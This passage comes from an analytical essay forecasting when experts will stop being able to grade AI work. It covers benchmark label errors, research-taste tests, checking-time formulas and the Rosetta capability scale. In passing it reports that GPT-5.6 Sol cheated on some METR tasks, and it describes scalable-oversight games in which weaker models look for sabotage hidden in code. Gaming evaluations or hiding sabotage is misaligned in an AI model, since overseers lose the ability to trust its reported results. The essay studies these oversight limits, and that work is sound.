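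The video seems the most interesting of these requirements, because a Lean file can't supply an author's explanation of the paper. An author who understands the paper can easily record one, which saves the referee some of the work of checking that understanding. But a clear explanation can accompany a wrong proof, and an author could memorize a script that an AI model wrote. Public submission may deter careless work more effectively, because it puts the author's reputation at risk. The limit of five hasn't prevented a doubling, though the total might have been higher without it.

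### Problems that nobody has solved

Some mathematical results are so easy to check that they need neither Lean nor a referee. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this in 1966 with the help of a computer:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm it, and it makes no difference how they found the numbers.

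FrontierMath: Open Problems, which uses checking programs written by experts, relies on the same property. Epoch AI's other set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Erdős, also doesn't need a human to grade solutions. It is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of open questions.

Tests like these avoid several problems of ordinary benchmarks. They have no answer key that could contain errors, and the answers can't have been memorised because nobody has found them yet. They also don't need a separate human baseline, because mathematicians' years of failed attempts already provide a rough one. However, the checking program can still be faulty, and one that accepts too much has the same kind of flaw as a Lean statement that is too weak. Having a mathematician confirm each success, as Epoch AI does, guards against this and takes little work while successes are rare.

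Scores on unsolved problems are harder to interpret. If a model solves none, the problems may be slightly beyond it or completely out of reach, and some may have no solution. Each problem can also be used only once, since later models can learn a published solution. A forecaster can use a set of these problems to date when models first do what experts could not, but learns little from it about how fast they approached that point. The set also leaves out problems whose solution would be a new theory or a long argument, unless someone formalises the statement first.

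### When the checker is a test suite

Programmers have used automated checkers for much longer than mathematicians have. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified are the programming equivalent of a theorem stated incorrectly in Lean.

A test suite is weaker than a Lean proof in one important respect. The proof covers every case that the statement mentions, while the tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Suppose that a program goes wrong on one input in a thousand. The chance that it passes 500 randomly chosen tests is

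0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the suite would usually miss the fault. It would take about 3,000 such tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. Good programmers do better by testing the cases where they expect trouble, but that again requires someone who knows where to expect it.

MirrorCode, the benchmark in which a model has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read, avoids the shortage of tests. The original program gives the right output for any input, so the testers can generate as many comparisons as they like without asking an expert for answers. They can therefore grade a rebuilt program of 16,000 lines that nobody has read. However, the method works only if a correct program already exists. It also rewards a model for copying the original's bugs, and it doesn't measure whether a person could understand or change the new code.

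*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) measured how much that omission matters. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the problem or broke something the tests didn't cover.

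The maintainers weren't perfectly consistent either. When METR showed them human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, they rejected about a third. The figure of roughly half allows for this. The agents couldn't revise their patches after a first review, as a human programmer normally would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what the agents could do. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so the share may be quite different for current models.

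The useful quantity for a forecast is the gap between the share of patches that pass the tests and the share that maintainers would accept. If the gap closes as models improve, test results will become a fair substitute for expert review in this kind of work. If it stays open, maintainers will still need to judge patches even after models pass every test, and the point at which experts can no longer grade the work will depend on how well maintainers can read code they did not write.

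## How is work graded when the true answer comes late or never?

Maintainers can at least run a patch and see what it does. But no program can check a researcher's decision about which problem to work on next, and often nobody finds out how the alternative would have gone. Researchers call skill at such decisions "research taste", which covers picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

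Three benchmarks from 2026 measure research taste in AI models, and they give very different impressions of it. TASTE uses expert opinion as the right answer, TasteVal uses the results of experiments, and IdeaTaste uses the papers that researchers went on to publish.

### Expert opinion as the answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what questions might have motivated 93 real proposals for a four-month fellowship, then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 (like a typical language model's output) to 5 (like the work of a full-time safety researcher).

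Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. For every 15 proposals, they had 90 minutes to work alone and 60 minutes to discuss, or ten minutes per proposal.

The scores researchers gave on their own were almost useless as labels. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, agreement was 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when the researcher had discussed the proposals and also reported strong confidence.

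Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, and they treated the confident researcher's preference as the right answer for each. To estimate how well a person would do, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the confident researcher. These scores favoured the same proposal as the confident researcher's 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, the two agreed 83% of the time.

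Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, matching 60% of the labels. That is barely distinguishable from luck, because with only 92 pairs, the best of 19 models that each followed a consistent but irrelevant rule would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5 may still have some skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. Newer models have not improved on it. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun with three of them, in which Astra scored below chance (50%) and the other two scored near it.

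A model that can't tell which proposal is better should score about 50%, and one that scores far below that must prefer what the experts disliked. Fable 5 seems to have done this on part of the test. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but 60% overall, so it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' scores on these pairs rose by 17 points. Some of what looks like bad taste therefore comes from misreading the task, which can be fixed.

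### What a match with experts is worth

A low score on TASTE could mean that a model judges proposals badly or that it judges them differently from these ten people. The benchmark can't separate the two, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

The calculation used earlier for GDPval gives a rough idea of what the scores would mean if each pair did have a true winner. If the researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 77% agreement would imply each was right 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score only 87%, and Fable 5's 60% would mean it was right about 64% of the time. But the researchers came from just two organisations and probably share some blind spots. If most of them undervalue a certain kind of project, a model that valued it correctly would lose points.

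Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. About 37% of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question, or ignorance of earlier work. More time would probably resolve many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which an experiment could settle. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and ease differently, and there may be no fact that would show who was right. The remaining 19% had other causes. Clearer labels might have helped in Mao's astronomy study, where kappa was 0.17, but they can't resolve disagreements about what a field ought to value.

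Someone could carry out the proposals and compare the results. The original fellowship projects were meant to take one or two researchers four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. If the generated projects need the same, carrying out the 50 proposals in the benchmark would take 17 to 33 researcher-years and up to $3 million of computing. People would still have to decide which results were more valuable.

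### Letting experiments decide

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids most of this difficulty by using problems whose results arrive within days. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI development, such as choosing the data to train a model on, and a program scores the solution. The model under test describes each experiment in words rather than writing code for it. A second model carries out the experiment and reports the results, and the first model decides what to try next. The second model is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in coding skill shouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, spread over at most five days.

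Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding model, at least two on each task. Before starting, they were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

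The model's multiplier compares how long the expert and the model took to reach the lower of their two final scores. For example, if the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did on average. Because there were so few tasks, the true multiplier could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The method may favour the humans, since it compares their best attempt with the average of the model's six attempts.

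The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be real because scores usually rise quickly at first and then flatten, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score much earlier. The three-month figure describes how fast models reach expert-level results and is little guide to how much better their results become.

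The choice between these trends can change a forecast. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

TasteVal and TASTE test slightly different skills. A TasteVal researcher learns from each experiment and can abandon a bad idea, whereas a TASTE judge has to assess a whole plan before anyone has started. TasteVal also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile one. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

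### Published papers as the reference

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with the papers that whole research communities went on to publish. AI agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, and the human papers came out in the same areas between January and August 2026. A language model summarised the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan of every proposal and paper. The study then measured how many of these five parts of each human paper matched some AI proposal, giving more weight to rarer kinds of match.

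The 2026 human papers also scored only 11% to 14% against each other on this measure, depending on the area. The agents reached 18% of that human level, so they matched roughly 2% of the weighted content. They reached 26% of the human level on the literature they cited.

A brilliant and original researcher could also get a low score. To test for this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so these models probably weren't having good ideas that everyone else had missed. But that conclusion depends on experts recognising good ideas, which they may not be able to do once models become much better than people.

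The match score also doesn't seem to track general ability. In the field of machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, scored 6.0% under one of the methods, while the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.3%. If people increasingly use AI to plan their papers, published work will come to resemble AI proposals, and scores could rise even if the models' taste doesn't improve.

### Forecasts that come true or don't

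Forecasting looks like a cleaner test, because events eventually show who was right. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances reported between January 2024 and March 2026. Models had to predict whether and when an advance would happen, identify the mechanism that would make it possible, and propose a way to achieve it.

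One advance, reported in December 2025, concerned drugs that strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the opioids' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, predicted that nobody would show this by that month. When asked for a date, it gave November 2029.

When tested on scientific advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism from four options 79.2% of the time. But it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The dates it predicted were 9.5 months too late on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are much better at understanding existing science than at anticipating new science.

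That may be true, but the yes-or-no score is weak evidence for it. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances it could have read about, because they came before its training data ended, so lack of foresight can't be the whole explanation. The questions may be part of the problem, since many of the "no" questions describe an altered version of a real finding, and a result that one paper didn't report may still turn up in another.

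The late dates could partly be due to how the advances were selected. If a discovery is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next four years, two years is a sensible guess. But GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025 and CUSP includes only advances reported by March 2026, so every discovery in the test arrived within about seven months of that cutoff. A two-year guess would look far too late each time. A fairer test would fix its questions beforehand and keep the ones about advances that never came.

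### The cost of waiting

Models keep changing while graders wait for an outcome. If outcomes take *L* months and ability doubles every *D* months, then by the time the verdict arrives the newest models are ahead of the graded one by

L / D doublings, or a factor of 2^(L/D)

If *L* is 12 and *D* is 4, the verdict applies to a model three doublings behind current ones, which are eight times as capable by whatever measure is doubling. In the table, *D* stays at 4 and the wait varies.

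| Outcome | Wait in months | Doublings | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full TasteVal attempt | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Carrying out a TASTE proposal | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Eight months of published papers, as in IdeaTaste | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| A tumour that becomes visible a year after the scan | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| A three-year clinical trial | 36 | 9 | 512 |

Donations in the persuasion study came right after the conversation, so the wait there was practically zero.

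The result depends heavily on which measure is doubling. TasteVal's compute multiplier doubles every 3.0 months (*D* = 3.0), so a year-old verdict is four doublings behind, a factor of 16. Its final scores double every 14.6 months (*D* = 14.6), so the same verdict is only 0.8 doublings behind, a factor of 1.8. A year-old verdict could therefore be badly out of date about how quickly models get results but still roughly right about how good those results are.

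Late outcomes are more useful for evaluating the experts who do the grading. Experts could record today which proposals they expect to succeed, and the results a year later would show how good their judgment was. Experts change much more slowly than models, so the results would still apply to them, though perhaps less to how well they judge the newest models' ideas. Somebody would also have to carry out a sample of the proposals the experts rejected, because otherwise nobody would learn whether those proposals were any good, as with Manheim's rejected medical treatments.

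### A real enzyme and a disputed discovery

Experts can disagree about a discovery even when they can examine it directly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026)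 reports that Anthropic had already said it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

Whether the finding was new depends partly on unpublished work, and whether Claude led the search depends on records of what people told the agents to do. Knowing more biology wouldn't settle either question. The discovery's importance was also unclear, because in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. A forecast that "an AI system will make an important biological discovery on its own" could therefore stay unresolved for years. A better forecast would specify who decides whether the finding is new and require the developer to release the records.

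Models might take over some of the literature searching. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a benchmark that Ai2, a research institute, has released to test how reliably models judge novelty. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work that found that model judges disagree with experts about novelty.

### Entering AI work in human contests

Burnham suggests submitting AI work to journals, awards and contests. When there is no true answer, a forecaster could still compare models with people, because the same judges would apply the same standard to both. But those judges have limited time.

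*Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes the judging of a three-day contest on responding to AI incidents, which received 234 entries. The organisers expected judges to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including written feedback. At that pace, reading every entry once takes 78 to 117 hours. If AI entries doubled the total, the organisers would need twice as many judges or have to halve the time spent on each report. Adamczewski suggests giving AI work 5% or 10% of reviewers' time, which would leave room for only 12 to 23 AI entries in a contest of this size. That might be enough to compare one model with the human entrants, but not to rank several similar models.

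Judges' standards also drift. Schipper had eight reports and read seven of them in one evening. He expected his standard to shift, and a script he used to check himself showed it had dropped by three quarters of a level. If the AI entries had been at the bottom of the pile, they would have benefited. Shuffling the entries would stop the drift from favouring either side, but the drift would still make individual scores less reliable.

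### Is the gap in the models or in the measurements?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Much of the recent evidence fits that description. A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and near-chance scores on TASTE both appeared in November 2026. In the same year, experts outperformed every model on EuroExec's business decisions. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them lead its general index of capabilities.

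There is good reason to expect that models really are better at solving problems a program can mark than at writing research plans. Developers can train a model on millions of problems that a program marks instantly, but they have no method as fast or reliable for marking research plans.

However, errors in the labels would make a gap appear to grow even if models were improving equally at both kinds of task. Suppose a model's true accuracy rises from 60% to 95% on each. On the kind with a perfect answer key, its measured score rises by the same amount. On the other, if the labels are right only 87% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the model's, its measured score rises from 57% to 83%, so the apparent gap grows from 3 points to 12. Label errors at that rate can't explain why scores on TASTE have stayed near 50%, though, because they would hide only about a quarter of any improvement.

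The choice of reference may explain more. In IdeaTaste, AI proposals matched human papers much less often on concrete approaches than on problems and motivations. In CUSP, GPT-5.4's proposed solutions scored 3.3 out of 10 for resembling the method researchers used, while models' feasibility scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.0. Both comparisons penalise an approach that would work but differs from the one people chose. TasteVal rewards any permitted approach that works, and the best model beat the experts on it. So models look better at choosing approaches when they are graded on results than when they are graded on matching human choices. Part of this difference must come from TasteVal's quick feedback, which most research lacks.

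To help separate the explanations, experts could read the experiment plans from pairs of TasteVal attempts, without seeing the results, and predict which attempt scored higher. If they predicted well, their opinions would deserve more weight on tasks that have no score, and a model's disagreement with them would be stronger evidence of poor judgment. If they did no better than chance, they would already be unable to grade this kind of work, and a model's low score against expert opinion would be weak evidence about its judgment.

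## How can the date be calculated from these trends?

To calculate when experts will no longer be able to grade AI work, a forecaster needs a quantity that changes at a known rate and the level at which grading fails. The quantity could be the time it takes to check a piece of work, the gap in ability between the model and its grader, or the error in the tests, which matters more as models make fewer mistakes. These three calculations can give dates years apart for the same field.

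### Checking time

Suppose the best models complete tasks that take a skilled person H hours, and H doubles every D months. If checking takes a fraction r of the time a person would need to do the work, an output at the frontier takes r × H hours to check. An organisation that can afford B hours of checking per output reaches its limit after

months = D × log₂(B / (r × H))

The logarithm is the number of times H can double before checking uses up the budget.

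H usually comes from the time horizon, which METR estimates from a curve that predicts a model's success from how long each task takes people. About half of a model's outputs are wrong on tasks of that length, so a grader's verdict is most valuable there.

In May 2026, METR's tasks could measure horizons of up to about 16 hours, so this example uses H = 16 hours, with D = 4 months and a budget of one expert's working week, B = 40 hours. GDPval's graders needed over an hour to compare work that takes a professional seven hours, which suggests r is roughly 0.15. Checking then takes 2.4 hours at the start. The budget is 16.7 times that, so checking time can double 4.06 times before reaching it. At four months per doubling, that takes about 16 months, which puts the limit in September 2027.

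METR has since updated its measurements with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. With H = 40 hours and D = 3.6 months, checking already takes six hours, which leaves 2.74 doublings, or 9.9 months. Counted from Astra's release in September 2026, the limit comes in July 2027, two months earlier than the May figures implied.

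Raising the checking budget tenfold, to 400 hours per output, would delay the limit by only 12 months at the current pace, because it allows log₂(10) = 3.3 more doublings. Faster checking has the same effect as a bigger budget. An AI assistant that halved the checking time would allow one more doubling, which is a delay of 3.6 months. Checking speed would have to double every 3.6 months to hold off the limit indefinitely.

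The calculation also assumes that r stays the same as tasks get longer. It could easily rise, because the reader of a long piece of work has to check how the parts fit together as well as each part. If r grows in proportion to Hˢ, the formula becomes

months = D / (1 + s) × log₂(B / (r × H))

If s = 0.5, r grows by 41% each time H doubles, and the 9.9 months fall to 6.6. If longer projects came with better tests, r could instead fall as H grows. With s = −0.5, the 9.9 months would become about 20. There seems to be no good measurement of s.

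### How well do we know H and D?

The doubling time depends on the period used to estimate it. METR (2026) reported three doubling times for the task suite it introduced in January 2026. The table shows the formula's result for each of these and for the November figure, with all other inputs unchanged.

| Source of the doubling time | D in months | Months to the limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 6.5 | 17.7 | Early 2028 |
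| Models since 2023 | 4.3 | 11.8 | September 2027 |
| Models since 2024 | 2.9 | 8.0 | May 2027 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 | 9.9 | July 2027 |

The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing. That hadn't happened by November. The post put the fast pace at tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the new figure. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also expected slower growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she describes her January forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

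There is also a statistical reason to distrust the trend. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks barely get harder for models as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated partly from the 2-to-30-minute range could be too short for longer horizons. The recent pace doesn't have this problem, because it is measured entirely above that range. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, or one doubling every 3.7 months.

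H itself is much less certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people 16 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours. It estimated the other 26, and most human times in the November suite are still estimates. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability.

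GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case because it cheated on some of the tasks, and its measured horizon depends on how those runs are scored. According to Metavert, the horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts them as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. With r = 0.15, B = 40 and D = 3.6, the limit for these three horizons would come 16 months after the June measurement, seven months after it, and immediately. H also already depends on how well people can grade, because somebody had to notice the cheating.

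Ordinary errors affect the date less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date of the limit by 4.3 months. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and moves the date by about one month.

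Part of this uncertainty is avoidable because the formula uses r and H only as a product, the number of hours it takes to check one output at the frontier. If METR's human times are twice what they should be, a value of r measured on the same tasks is half what it should be, and the errors cancel. Timing experts directly as they check the newest models' longest successful work would be better still, and repeating this every few months would also show whether r is rising.

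A deeper objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. The real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, as Faisal reports, and the extrapolated estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Dividing H by 33 would postpone the limit by five doublings, or 18 months, and by more if real-work horizons also grow more slowly, as Naam argues. But a model's failed work needs checking too, so the workload depends on the length of the tasks people hand over, whether or not the model succeeds at 80% of them.

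The formula also dates the limit only for the longest work a model can do. On these numbers, an expert with a week available could still check a 40-hour project after July 2027. Projects of more than about 270 hours would be too long to check whole, but some of them will divide into parts that people can check separately. METR avoids tasks that split easily, so its trend is little help in estimating how often that will be possible.

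### Software, documents and proofs

Running the same calculation for three kinds of output takes several guesses. Central values come first, with ranges in brackets.

| Output | H and its date | D | r | B in hours | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects | 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 | 0.15 (0.05–0.3) | 40 (20–80) | July 2027 | December 2026 to April 2028 |
| Professional documents | 7 hours, August 2025 | 7 | 0.25 (0.15–0.5) | 8 (4–20) | November 2026 | September 2025 to early 2028 |
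| Proofs in prose | 80 hours, June 2026 | 3.6 | 0.15 (0.1–0.3) | 40 (20–200) | December 2026 | May 2026 to November 2027 |

For software, r is low when the code is clear and has tests that a reviewer can rely on, and high when the reviewer has to reconstruct the design. B is higher than for documents because companies already spend a lot on reviewing software before they release it.

For documents, the starting point is Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, which won or tied almost half its comparisons on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. Nobody has published a doubling time for such work. METR found that other fields follow exponential trends similar to software's, but the table uses the older, slower pace of seven months because models seem to improve more slowly where quality is a matter of judgment. With D = 3.6, the central date would already have passed, in April 2026. The central r is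 higher than GDPval's 0.15 because confirming a document is right takes longer than choosing the better of two.

The specialists at the second First Proof meeting spent about 12 hours on each proof, which matches r = 0.15 if each result would have taken a mathematician 80 hours. The 80 hours is a guess, but it doesn't affect the central date; the 12 hours does. The calculation uses the doubling time for software.

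The central dates for documents and proofs are close to the present. For documents, this means that a professional with one working day can no longer properly check work that would take a colleague about 32 hours, though most office documents take much less time than that. In mathematics, AI systems may already be ahead of the trend. First Proof's refereeing rate was at least an hour a page, so OpenAI's 1,147-page prose version of the Yang–Mills proof would take over 1,100 hours to referee, far more than the top of the range for B.

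### The ability gap

Even with unlimited time, an expert may fail to see what is wrong with a model's work. Forecasting when that will happen requires measuring models and graders on the same scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale for models. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the difference between them:

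expected score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark change with capability. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common.

In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale. It collected human scores from published studies, sorted them by level of expertise, and entered each group as if it were another model.

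| Group | Capability | When models reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | About late 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is exactly at the level of a domain expert, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, is at 2.81. To estimate when a model will reach the level of the top performer, the lab extended a straight line through the leading models and got a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028. The committee's date in the table comes from a line that rises by about 0.8 a year, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to the top performer in October 2027. The lab described the frontier in 2026 as almost at committee level.

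The human positions rest on very few scores. The committee's two scores are 35% on FrontierMath, which counts every problem that any of several teams solved in four and a half hours, and 79.6% on a finance benchmark, which is the rate at which experts agreed with one another rather than a test score. The top performer's two scores are both 90%. One is from a triple gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on a set of competition problems, and the other is from the best player of a game about recognising places from photographs. Leading models had passed 90% on the competition problems well before 2026, so the photograph game probably explains much of the 4.53. October 2027 may therefore be closer to the date when models beat a very good player of that game than to the date when they outclass the best scientists.

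The domain expert's position is only slightly more certain. It is based on two expert groups' scores on GPQA's diamond subset, 81.2% and 69.7%, and an estimate for MMLU. The 81.2% overstates expert accuracy because the subset kept questions that the original experts had answered correctly.

A single scale also fits people badly. When the lab used all 38 benchmarks, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were hard for models, so their high scores produced inflated estimates of their ability. The lab removed eight benchmarks to restore a sensible order, so the scale applies only to technical and scientific questions with definite answers.

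Even an accurate scale would show only when models overtake people at answering, and experts can often grade a model that outscores them. Calculating the date also requires knowing how quickly a grader's success falls as the model's lead grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this with AI models in place of people, using weaker models to oversee stronger ones in games such as judging a debate or finding sabotage hidden in code. In its framework, the overseer's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as the opponent's lead in skill at the game grows. A lead in general ability helps more in some games than in others, and in some games greater ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. So a lead that ruins one kind of grading may barely affect another.

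The same curve can turn a gap into a date. Suppose that experts catch 90% of errors when the model is at their own level, and that each further point on the Rosetta scale lowers the log-odds of catching an error by k. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).) Their success falls to 80% when the gap reaches

gap = (ln(0.9 / 0.1) − ln(0.8 / 0.2)) / k = 0.81 / k

If k = 1 and models gain 0.8 points a year, experts reach the limit about a year after models overtake them. A single domain expert would reach it in spring 2026, a committee in late 2026 and a top performer in October 2028. With k = 2 the delay is six months, and with k = 0.5 it is two years. Replacing a single expert with a committee adds 0.43 points, which postpones the limit by about half a year.

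The 90% figure and the value of k are both invented, and the experts in *EduPanel* fell far short of 90%. Measuring k would take one experiment, in which the same human experts look for planted errors in the work of two models far apart on the scale. The curves that Engels and colleagues found can't be used to estimate k, because the overseers in that study were AI models.

The assumed growth of 0.8 a year may also be out of date. A METR investigation, discussed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The measure was an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which is built on the Rosetta method. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times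 the earlier pace.

If progress across the whole frontier had doubled in speed in October 2025, models would reach the top performer's level in October 2026, a year earlier than the lab forecast. At 1.3 times the old pace, they would reach it in April 2027, and at 3 times, in June 2026. One company's internal models don't represent the whole frontier, but a straight-line forecast made in March 2026 now seems more likely to be too late than too early.

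### The noise floor

A benchmark can also stop being useful because its own errors outnumber the model's. Let e be the share of all questions that a model really gets wrong, b the share on which a faulty question or key costs it the point, and g the share on which a grader rejects a right answer. If these don't overlap, most of the recorded failures come from the test once

e < b + g

The recorded score is 1 − e − b − g, so the benchmark reaches this noise floor at a score of

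1 − 2 × (b + g)

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. The hidden tests serve as both key and grader, so that figure covers b and g together and puts the floor at 67%. The best published scores passed 67% in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI stopped reporting results in February 2026. For more than half a year before then, most of the failures recorded on the field's standard measure of coding progress had come from faults in the benchmark. The true floor may be lower, because the audit examined only tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently.

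Faulty tasks can make rapid progress look slow. The best result rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If faulty tasks lowered every model's score by the same 16.4 points, the share of real failures would have fallen from 8.7% to 2.7%, a drop of more than two thirds. Memorisation probably accounts for some of that drop.

To forecast the floor for a benchmark that is still in use, suppose that real failures halve every h months:

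months = h × log₂(e / (b + g))

Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers of the corrected FrontierMath in about June 2026. If 3% of the problems are still faulty, the model's real failure rate is 10%. That rate must halve 1.7 times to reach the benchmark's floor, where real failures are only as common as faulty problems. This would happen in April 2027 if the rate halves every 6 months (h = 6), and in early 2028 if it halves every 12 months (h = 12). If 6.5% of the problems were still faulty, the benchmark would already have reached its floor with this score.

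When people compare two outputs, their mistakes can help the model as well as hurt it, and the condition changes. If graders pick the better output with probability a, most of a model's recorded losses are mistakes once it deserves to win more than a share a of comparisons. Putting t = a into the earlier formula for the measured win rate gives

a² + (1 − a)²

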